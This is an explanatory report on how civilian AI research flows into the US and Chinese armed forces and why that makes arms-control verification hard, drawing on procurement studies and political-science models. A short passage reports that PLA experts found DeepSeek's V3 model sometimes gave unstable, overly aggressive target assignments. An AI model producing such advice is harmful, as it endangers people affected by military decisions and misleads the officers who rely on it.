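# Civil-military integration of AI research and its effect on arms-control negotiations

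## What civil-military integration of AI means

Civil-military integration is the sharing of research, products, people and facilities between a country's civilian economy and its armed forces. It is extensive in artificial intelligence (AI) because armed forces now get much of their AI from companies and universities that do mainly civilian work. This complicates arms control, because a government that wants to limit a rival's military AI is dealing with a technology that the rival's hospitals, banks and farms also use. The government may also start to see the rival's ordinary research as preparation for war.

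The idea of civil-military integration is older than the current interest in AI. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Assessing the Potential for Civil-Military Integration* (1994), described it as the merging of the defence industry with the much larger commercial one, so that the same technologies, workers, equipment and buildings serve both. This works only with dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, and that every modern arms control deal limits something with some civilian value. Calling AI "dual use" therefore does little to distinguish it from other technology, and it helps to look at what happens to a particular piece of AI when an army takes it over.

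### One model, two uses

Suppose a company builds a model that recognises crops in satellite images, and an agriculture ministry uses it to forecast the harvest. *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (2025), for example, describes how a general satellite-data model called Presto was adapted to map crops, and how the same procedure was used in WorldCereal, a global crop-mapping system.

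The company's model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, a program repeatedly runs images through the network, measures how wrong the output is and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The final weights are what the company has paid for, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and adapt it. Specialised chips perform the arithmetic, and the total number of operations used in training is called the training compute.

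According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the first layers of an image model might pick out edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns such as faces or objects. The layers that detect edges in a wheat field can also detect the edges of a lorry, so an army that wants to find vehicles can start with the crop model. Its engineers replace the part that produces the answers and train the model a little further on labelled pictures of trucks and tanks. This further training of a finished model on a small, specialised dataset is called fine-tuning. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same steps as the normal way to adapt a satellite-image model to a new task. Sometimes even fine-tuning is unnecessary. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) describes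 a model called TESSERA, whose developers report that its output matched or beat specialised models on five very different tasks with only a handful of labelled examples.

However, many crop maps rely on images in which one pixel covers about ten metres of ground, which is too coarse to show a truck. The conversion works well only if the original model also learned from finer images. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* lists a family of Google models that did, with training images ranging from ten metres a pixel down to ten centimetres.

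The army's version differs from the civilian one in three ways. Its labelled data shows vehicles instead of fields, its users are artillery staff instead of a ministry's statisticians, and its output goes to a program that passes coordinates to a gun or a drone instead of one that draws maps. The same chips can train both versions, and most of the weights are identical or nearly so. Most of the staff could also be the same people, since labelling pictures and training networks takes the same skills whatever is in the pictures.

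The crop model is small and narrow, but the same logic applies to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its first and longest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting one afterwards is much cheaper. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper written at OpenAI, argues that this generality lowers the cost of moving from civilian to military work: a model that answers customers' questions can sort intelligence reports, and one that helps doctors with diagnosis could help medics decide whom to treat first on a battlefield.

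### Five routes into the armed forces

The simplest route is to buy the finished product. An army could subscribe to the crop survey as the agriculture ministry does, perhaps to estimate an enemy's food supply for the next winter. Governments have been moving towards this kind of purchase for decades. The economist Sharon Belenzon found that commercial contracts rose from 6 to 14 percent of all US government contracts between 1998 and 2015, while contracts for research and development fell from 25 to 7 percent.

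Armed forces also adapt models that others have made, as in the vehicle-finding example. Open-weight models make this easy because anyone may download their weights, the component that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) singles out as allowing extensive fine-tuning. Ukraine does this extensively. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes engineers who build on open-source image-recognition software and train small models on small datasets, some of them collected from social media. They load the results onto cheap chips that fit many kinds of drone. Better recognition software has increased the distance at which a drone can identify a target in combat from 300 metres to about a kilometre. The developers of the original software may not know that it is being used this way.

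Defence ministries also fund university research. A ministry might pay a laboratory to work on recognising small objects in poor light, which is useful in both farming and gunnery, and the laboratory might publish its results openly. Joint papers are a rough indicator of such ties. *Military Applications of Machine Learning* (2024), a count of scientific publications, shows that the US Army published jointly with the University of California San Diego and the University of Virginia in 2018, and with Harvard and Emory soon after. It is contentious how far accepting this money makes a researcher part of the military effort. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) calls such funding a form of enlistment, and one of its authors acknowledges that military funding partly supports his work, though not that paper.

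People also bring AI expertise from civilian to military work. An engineer who leaves the crop company for a weapons maker still knows which training methods fail and how to label images well, even if she takes no model weights with her. This is probably the hardest kind of transfer for outsiders to track, because a job change leaves so little evidence.

Finally, the two sides can share data centres. In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment had in mind factories that made defence and commercial goods on one production line. A cloud company that rents the same chips to a crop surveyor and an army is a close modern equivalent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the risk that a state might use nominally civilian computing power for military work that breaks an agreed norm. The paper leaves open how much this matters, since states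 may often trust their intelligence services to find the important military sites.

An army can use several of these routes at once, and the United States and China both run large programmes to widen them.

### Why the flow reversed

During the Cold War, technology more often moved from military to civilian use than the reverse. States paid for much of the advanced research, and civilian products followed. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government funded nearly two-thirds of the country's research and development, much of it for defence, according to War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026). Its share is now below a fifth, and industry pays for about three-quarters. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) contrasts the satellite navigation system GPS, the usual example of the old pattern, with AI, where most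 of the interesting advances happen in commercial firms.

In the old pattern, inventions spread from the defence sector to civilian use, but the sector itself remained separate, so this was not integration in the present sense. The Office of Technology Assessment found that over four decades the American defence industry had become largely isolated from commercial industry, which raised the price of weapons and cut the armed forces off from fast-moving civilian technology.

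AI began in the old way, with public money paying for early programs from the 1950s on. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* credits that funding with advancing machine learning, neural networks and image recognition before private firms used them to build today's systems. The next step cost more, and companies were better able to pay for it. Training a leading model takes enormous numbers of chips, scarce specialists and data gathered from across the internet. A company can recover the cost by selling one model to millions of customers, but an army training a model for its own use must cover the whole cost itself. Because the models are general, the commercial product is often good enough for military work, or can be made so with fine-tuning. The shift away from public funding is incomplete, since the Pentagon, the US defence department, is still the dominant funder of engineering research, according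 to War on the Rocks.

### Arms control and the need to check

A military that draws on the civilian economy in this way is hard to bind by agreement. Arms control means limits that states agree to place on weapons, their development or their use. The most widely accepted definition, proposed by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin in 1961, is broader and covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent or less expensive to prepare for. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 written agreements since 1713, some full treaties and others political or military arrangements.

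Arms control here also includes non-binding commitments. Many states, for instance, have endorsed a set of principles for military AI, though Hickey thinks it remains to be seen what these will mean for testing in practice. Governments do not always negotiate in order to disarm. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three motives, disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side, and finds all three in the American approach to the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

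Whatever the motive, parties usually want verification, which means ways to check that the other side is keeping an agreement. A state that holds back while its rival arms in secret may end up worse off than if it had never signed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this formally with two states, one of which might arm while the other watches. The watched state will comply if the reward for complying, weighted by the chance that cheating is detected, exceeds its expected gain from arming secretly. The argument for monitoring is that it raises the chance of detection.

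Inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, no deal is workable if the monitoring needed to reassure one side would give that side too large a military advantage over the other, however much money the deal would save both states.

How bad this bind is depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe, who compared 24 kinds of armament, trace it to two attributes.

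One is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Low distinguishability creates a detection problem, meaning that it is hard to gather enough information to notice a violation. The problem is severe for the crop model. After fine-tuning, the version that finds vehicles is a file of numbers on a server, about the same size as the version that finds wheat, and a satellite photograph of the data centre can't show which one is there. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to see the training data, test the model, or find out what it is connected to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that existing verification relies on physical measurements that experts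 can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent yet.

The other attribute is ubiquity, or how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. (Vaynman and Volpe call it "integration", which is easy to confuse with civil-military integration.) Ubiquity creates a disclosure problem, the risk that inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. Nuclear plants tend to be separate from other facilities, so an inspector visiting one learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. But a visit to a civilian drone factory, meant only to confirm that it makes no armed drones, could reveal to a rival the country's capacity for military production and the design of a valuable commercial power system.

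An inspector looking for the altered crop model would be in a similar position. The same data centre may hold a bank's records, the company's unreleased products and the army's supply software. Closer inspection makes a violation easier to detect but puts more of these unrelated secrets at risk.

There are four views on how to deal with this difficulty. Some people think AI is too widely used for a treaty to limit it. Others would deny rivals access to the technology. A third group wants rules on military use that leave research alone, and a fourth wants rules on computing power that apply to whoever uses it. They disagree about whether anyone can tell military AI from civilian AI, whether governments can commit the companies they depend on, what earlier negotiations over dual-use technology achieved, and how access controls, such as export licences and blacklists, have affected talks between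 the United States and China.

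## How the American and Chinese armed forces obtain civilian AI

China and the United States have both made it national policy for their armed forces to use AI produced by civilian companies and universities. Purchasing records and policy papers since 2023 support only part of the common claim that Chinese companies obey the Communist Party's orders, whereas the Pentagon has to sign contracts with firms that are free to refuse.

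### Two national policies

Military-civil fusion is China's state strategy for civil-military integration. It grew out of a 1978 reform in which Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods, both to help the civilian economy and to make the arms makers more efficient. A study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), dates the present strategy to 2007, under Hu Jintao. Xi Jinping has since made it central to defence policy. The state now tries to move civilian technology into the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and to let civilian firms bid for defence contracts so that the state-owned arms makers face some competition. Chinese officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in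 public, but McFaul and colleagues see no change in the goals.

The United States has no single name for its policy. The main text is the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued on 9 January. In it, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He wrote that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI that does not quite do what people intend.

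Hegseth attached seven "pace-setting projects" to the strategy, each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration to users due within six months. Three concern fighting. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology firms test new ways to fight with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to manage battles from campaign planning to individual strikes. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant deals with deterrence. The last two are for everyday work: GenAI.mil, a portal through which staff use commercial models, and Enterprise Agents, which automates office tasks.

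On 5 June President Trump extended much of this to the intelligence agencies and every other agency with a national security role, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). These agencies are now to use commercial and open-source AI by default, but may build or customise their own where a commercial product would be insecure or unsuited to the mission. Trump also ordered the creation of a reserve of AI specialists from outside government to help with national security problems when needed.

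The memorandum also instructs defence and intelligence officials to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced technology through partnerships. These may include vetting the companies' staff and giving the companies the kind of technical support that arms makers already receive. The threat of theft is a good enough reason for this, but a company that mainly sells chatbots would then have the security arrangements of a weapons maker, and an analyst in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether it also does military work.

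### Who the suppliers are

The best public evidence on China's suppliers comes from the PLA's own contract award notices. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices for AI-related contracts, published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, used language models again to extract the winners, bidders and prices, and checked a sample by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including language models, autonomous vehicles, virtual-reality equipment, logistics systems and data processing.

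3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies where they could, looked up the 338 organisations with two or more contracts, and sorted them into three classes.

| Supplier class | Organisations | Share of the 338 | Contracts with a known price, total | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | 12% | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
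| Research institutions | 55 | 16% | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 72% | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

In this study, nontraditional vendors are companies that report no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, the most of any class. They made up three-quarters of repeat winners, but most of them are small, so this figure does not measure their share of China's military AI supply. State-owned firms took about 63 percent of the money that the researchers could trace. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most awards were state-owned firms or research institutions close to the defence sector. China Electronics Technology Group led the state-owned firms with 90 contracts.

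Some of the vendors are also only loosely "private". The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. It belonged to the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among those who ultimately benefited from the new ownership. Sichuan Tengden, whose founder used to design fighters for a state-owned aircraft maker, has taken large investments from two regional governments. It sold the PLA a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001, one of the first known cases of a firm outside state ownership supplying a complete weapons system. McFaul and colleagues accept that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

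The universities are just as hard to sort. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by the risk that their work serves the military. Of the 51 universities with two or more awards, 29 were rated "high" or "very high", 14 were rated "medium" or "low", and eight were not on the institute's list. East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software that models the surroundings of unmanned vehicles. An inspector could not rely on institutions' reputations to compile a list of the places in China that do military AI research.

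American suppliers are fewer and much larger than Chinese ones. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX (which has absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Together they supply most of what an AI user needs, including chips, data centres and models.

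The ceilings of the Pentagon's four 2025 contracts total $800 million, and the 2,090 Chinese contract notices that give a price total $535.5 million over two years. We can't tell from these figures which military pays more for AI, because the Pentagon may spend less than the ceilings and the Chinese total excludes all secret work. But the Pentagon's individual deals are much larger than the average Chinese contract, which was worth about $250,000, and they are with companies whose products many civilians also use.

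### On what terms

AI companies usually attach a usage policy to their models that lists what customers may not do with them. Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models free from policies that may limit lawful military applications, and gave its buyers 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon was already applying the idea in May, when the eight companies agreed to "lawful operational use". Anthropic had by then lost its place as a supplier in a dispute over limits on military use.

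Under this formula, if a treaty or an act of Congress made some military use of AI unlawful, the suppliers' contracts would stop covering that use without renegotiation. A non-binding declaration would not change what the contracts cover.

Trump's memorandum also addresses the concern that a supplier might switch off its product. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit of several federal agencies by GAO, Congress's auditors, officials said their agencies often buy AI as a service, with the vendor supplying capabilities and results continuously. They also reported trouble with contract terms, costs and the protection of government data. A vendor that runs the service can change or stop it, so Trump ordered agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their people depend on, or materially change it without the government's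 knowledge and approval.

As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though exceptions may last up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects those policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). Those policies include some limits on the government, such as a ban on unlawful surveillance, but the American privacy group EPIC dismisses the language on civil liberties as lip service (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

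The public Chinese contracts are mostly for specific pieces of work. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a second CSET study, examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets, many set deadlines of three to six months, and the researchers found none for a major weapons system. Companies still have good reasons to bid. Margins can be higher than in the crowded civilian market, registered military suppliers get subsidies and prestige, and a firm that does well on an advertised contract may gain access to contracts that the PLA does not advertise.

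Armed forces can obtain a civilian AI model without involving the company that trained it. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, identified dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that requested tools based on the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Most of the contracts went to private firms that build such tools. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds computing equipment around Huawei chips and has clearance for classified projects. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports similar requests for models from Alibaba and iFlytek.

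DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so a contractor can install a copy on the PLA's own computers, and DeepSeek cannot switch it off. This gives the PLA some of the independence that Trump wants American agencies to secure by contract. Ukraine's drone engineers have the same freedom with the open-source software they adapt. The Pentagon also sees an advantage in open-source models. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said the May agreements were meant to provide them along with proprietary models.

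### How fast

Hegseth ordered that the latest models reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. GenAI.mil, the portal for staff, has moved more slowly. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that other companies' models would soon follow. In June 2026 OpenAI expected to join in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did not appear until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

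*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that months of security testing came first. The delay is not quite a fair test of the 30-day rule, because adding a new supplier to a secure network takes more work than updating a model already on it. Still, the portal offered only one company's models for almost nine months, and for part of that time Michael was publicly calling it irresponsible to rely on any one partner.

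Use of generative AI in the Pentagon has grown greatly since Trump returned to office in 2025, when about 80,000 people there were using it. A senior official told a conference that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's roughly three million people had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million used such tools nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the same week, gives a figure that is hard to reconcile with the 1.7 million total.

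It is less certain how much GenAI.mil helps its users. The portal handles sensitive but unclassified material, and much of the work is planning, logistics and administration. An official cited in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) said that 20 minutes at home with a commercial model achieves what takes four hours on government systems. The official also complained of being unable to build agents on the portal, although the Pentagon had counted hundreds of thousands of agents there by May. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the conference that a shortage of computing capacity would be difficult to overcome.

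The Pentagon has shown that it can replace an AI supplier on its classified networks fairly fast. Anthropic's models were at first the only ones of their kind there. By 10 September, about half a year after the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove them, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, according to Michael, who expected to finish that month. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's military decision-support software, had switched months earlier. If the forces can switch commercial models in the middle of operations, a restriction on any single company's model would not delay them for long.

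The PLA was also quick to try new civilian models. FDD's *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, relays a March 2025 newspaper report that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's latest models in a range of non-combat roles. DeepSeek had released its R1 model only that January. This does not show that the PLA is faster than the Pentagon, because a few trials are much easier to arrange than a service for three million people. The short deadlines in the PLA's requests do not show it either, because Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the resulting proposals led to anything that worked or that the PLA adopted.

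Chinese military researchers are divided about DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau found support at the National University of Defence Technology and at a leading aircraft design institute, where researchers liked the models' modest computing needs. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy thought DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small autonomous platforms. They also said its V3 model sometimes produced unstable advice, such as overly aggressive target assignments.

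### What an outsider can see

Some of the PLA's requests are surprisingly specific. Probasco and colleagues describe one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles, and several for making and detecting deepfakes. Another was for testing encryption methods, including one that the Japanese government probably used until 2013. According to the researchers, the PLA publishes these requests because it wants to reach companies outside the traditional arms industry. Since it does not know which companies might solve its problems, it has to describe them in public, and in this respect military-civil fusion has made China's plans easier to study.

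The PLA can remove public access to its procurement documents at any time. The requests that Probasco and colleagues quoted are no longer online, and the researchers did not cite them individually because of the documents' sensitivity, so the quotations are hard to check. McFaul and colleagues, who studied award notices, had no access to classified contracts and were missing a set of notices from early 2023. They do not regard their collection as representative of everything the PLA buys.

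Reuters could not verify all the tenders the Jamestown Foundation found, according to a report in the Taipei Times (2025). Taiwan News reports that Reuters counted about a dozen tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. Even several dozen would be a tiny number on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. The tenders are good evidence that parts of the PLA want these models, but weak evidence of how widely they use them.

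Outsiders know more about American intentions than about Chinese ones. Hegseth's strategy and Trump's memorandum are public, apart from a classified annex to each, and reporters can question the officials who carry them out. Outsiders can also analyse federal AI contracts. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) does so and concludes that the government is still experimenting and that the spending centres on the Defence Department.

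The most sensitive deals are the least documented. The Pentagon's announcement of the eight agreements gave no prices, start dates or model names. DefenseScoop could not determine which of the companies already had permission to operate on classified networks, and the Pentagon's spokespeople did not answer its questions. In July, Senator Warren's office sent its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), which addressed what the Pentagon tells Congress and the public about how it uses these tools. Chinese scholars also have the Pentagon's announcement to work from, and Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis of the boundaries of American military AI, quotes it at the start.

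American researchers can find out some of what the PLA has asked companies to build, and Chinese researchers can read what American leaders have ordered. But neither can see which models the other side runs on its classified networks or what the models do there, which they would need to know to check compliance with most limits on military AI.

### Command or contract?

The bidding for China's military AI contracts looks like a real competition. Nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61 percent of the contracts for which they had a recorded bid, and state-owned firms won 63 percent. These rates are rough, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, but they do not suggest that private bidders are included only to make the process look competitive. The state would also have little reason to advertise thousands of small contracts or subsidize the winners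 if it could simply order any company to hand over its AI. There is still some evidence that China's integration runs on command, since the Party's leaders set the strategy, state-owned firms receive most of the money, and regional governments invest in some of the private companies.

Private firms also face obstacles that a government determined to mobilise them would presumably have removed. Many of the PLA's requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes start-ups even though new companies produce some of the best AI. The rule is not universal, and the PLA has asked for models from DeepSeek, founded in 2023. McFaul and colleagues conclude that private firms still face high barriers and that the state protects its own arms makers from competition, especially in major weapons. They also leave open whether military-civil fusion caused the growth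 in private suppliers. China's civilian technology industry grew enormously in the same years, and some of these firms may simply have seen the PLA as another customer.

American integration is contractual, but it also involves compulsion. Hegseth told his staff to treat obstacles as if the country were at war, and set up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. Trump has ordered agencies to drop companies, including subcontractors, whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with his policies. When Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic was still able to refuse the terms and take the government to court.

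It is much harder to find out whether a Chinese company could do the same. The published notices cover contracts that firms chose to compete for, but state pressure would more likely show up in secret or uncontested work. The records also would not show which companies quietly declined to bid, or which wanted to decline but were afraid to.

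## The view that AI is too widely used to be limited by treaty

Neither the United States nor China can see which models the other runs on its classified networks, and some people conclude that a treaty limiting military AI is not worth pursuing. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the case bluntly. Arms control, they argue, works by counting weapons and capping their number, but AI is a general capability that depends on chips, electricity and engineers. The same model might help a lawyer in the morning and a criminal in the afternoon, and an inspector would find nothing different about it. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument.)

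More careful versions of the argument come from political science, where researchers have studied why some weapons are harder to limit than others.

### Why inspections can rule out a deal

Coe and Vaynman ask why two rivals rarely save the money they would spend on arms by agreeing to whatever outcome their arms race would have produced. They think the obvious explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

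In their model, one state might arm and the other watches. In each period the watcher either offers a division of whatever the two are disputing or takes some costly action, such as going to war or building up its own forces. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest secretly in arms. If the watcher catches it investing, the deal ends, along with the concessions that came with it. Leaving aside a discount for future periods, the watched state does better by complying if

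(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the effort. S is the largest reward the watcher can offer for compliance, which equals the amount the deal saves the two sides combined. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than under punishment. λ also appears on the left because a successful effort always becomes public, which ends the reward.

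Suppose that S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 5 percent chance of success in each period, the watcher must detect about 11 percent of unsuccessful efforts in order to deter cheating. If the chance is 10 percent, it must detect 33 percent. Suppose also that inspections able to detect more than 20 percent would reveal so much about the other side's defences that the watcher would do better to attack than to keep the deal. The two states could then limit the slower weapon, with the 5 percent chance, but not the faster one.

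An army that can convert a civilian model to military use by fine-tuning it can do so relatively quickly, and inspectors would have to visit data centres that hold many unrelated secrets.

Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in three settings: Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together these account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, the United States could not be sure that the banned weapons were gone without inspecting Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service, but what inspectors learned there could have helped a coup against him. The trade-off arises in very different circumstances, though three settings can't show that it explains most failures of arms control.

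For simplicity, the model assumes that inspections cost nothing to run, that arming is a yes-or-no choice, and that both sides know all the odds and payoffs. Coe and Vaynman expect that relaxing the first two assumptions would usually change little. The model also treats arming purely as an expense, so that a deal saves money, and this assumption fits AI badly. Much of the investment in AI pays for itself through civilian customers and would continue under a treaty, so a deal might save little and give each side less reason to comply.

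On the other hand, Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections reveal nothing else of military value, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. The sceptics' case therefore depends on inspections of AI being dangerous as well as difficult. A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state was complying would in principle remove the danger. States may not trust such an inspector, though, since the United States reportedly used the UN inspections in Iraq for spying.

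### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why this trade-off is so much worse for some technologies than for others. They judge distinguishability, the ease of telling military from civilian uses, by four attributes:

- whether the military and civilian versions look different;
- whether their makers develop and produce them differently;
- whether their users deploy them differently;
- how long it takes to convert one into the other.

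The crop-recognition model would do badly on all of these except perhaps deployment, if someone could see that its output goes to a gun.

They judge ubiquity by how wide a technology's range of uses is and how much each additional unit costs, since cheap technology spreads more easily. They score military and civilian ubiquity separately because the two create different risks. If many weapons share a technology, an inspector who studies one may learn the weak points of the others. The inspector will also see nearby equipment, which a common military technology tends to have around it. Civilian ubiquity mainly puts trade secrets at risk. Combining the two dimensions gives four situations.

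| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects: states need few inspections and risk little from them | Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them |
| Many uses | Modest prospects: inspections are risky, but states can restrict them or rely on their own intelligence | "Dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them |

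To test this, Vaynman and Volpe collected 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as vehicles for weapons in the modern era. Five changed character over time, making 29 episodes in all. For each episode, they wrote a case study, scored the technology "high" or "low" on each dimension, and looked at whether states reached an agreement, what monitoring it included, and what worried the negotiators.

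The two episodes with the best predicted prospects, long-range rockets after 1970 and early space technology, both produced agreements. Six episodes involved technologies that had few uses but whose military and civilian uses were hard to distinguish. States accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear and chemical technology and a narrow agreement on early biological weapons, but they did not limit early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles. The largest group, sixteen episodes, involved technologies with many uses that were easy to distinguish, such as warships and tanks. States limited most of these with restricted inspections or none, although in three episodes the victors of a war imposed the limits on the losers.

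Five episodes fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. The only agreement among them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their own theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral.

Perhaps the most persuasive evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian versions became easier or harder to tell apart, because the same rivals can be compared before and after the change over a fairly short time. Agreements on long-range rockets came after military rockets began to look different from civilian ones, while talks on anti-satellite weapons failed after military and civilian spacecraft became harder to distinguish.

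AI is not one of the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe discuss it in their conclusion. They expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Any sign of military use would probably be hidden in the code, and states would refuse to reveal algorithms that they also use in other weapons and products. They suggest that states might do better to manage each other's behaviour by watching the effects of what others do instead of what they build or own.

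### Whether states would want a limit

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) treats desirability and feasibility as separate tests, because a limit that states could verify would still fail if they did not want it.

In one analysis, the desirability of arms control depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its "horribleness", which covers needless suffering, indiscriminate killing and the danger of upsetting the political or international order. States have mostly given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are more useful to them. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether governments can make their own forces obey it, whether they can verify that others comply, and how many states have to join.

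AI as a whole does poorly on both tests. Many armed forces expect it to transform warfare, although Lamberth and Scharre suspect that their spending falls short of their rhetoric. A great many states would have to join a treaty. People also disagree about what counts as AI, so banning it entirely would be about as impractical as banning industrialisation would have been in the nineteenth century. If the forbidden capability lies in the software, a state can install it after the inspectors leave, much more quickly than it could build another missile.

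A state that expects a decisive lead has a further reason to refuse. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would warn each other of large training runs. If either country expected a lead in AI to bring a lasting monopoly, it would have no incentive to take part, because warning its rival would only weaken that advantage. Dodge and Hochberg make the related argument that China now favours limits because it is behind in chips and in the most capable models, and because it intends to cheat while American law holds American companies to the rules.

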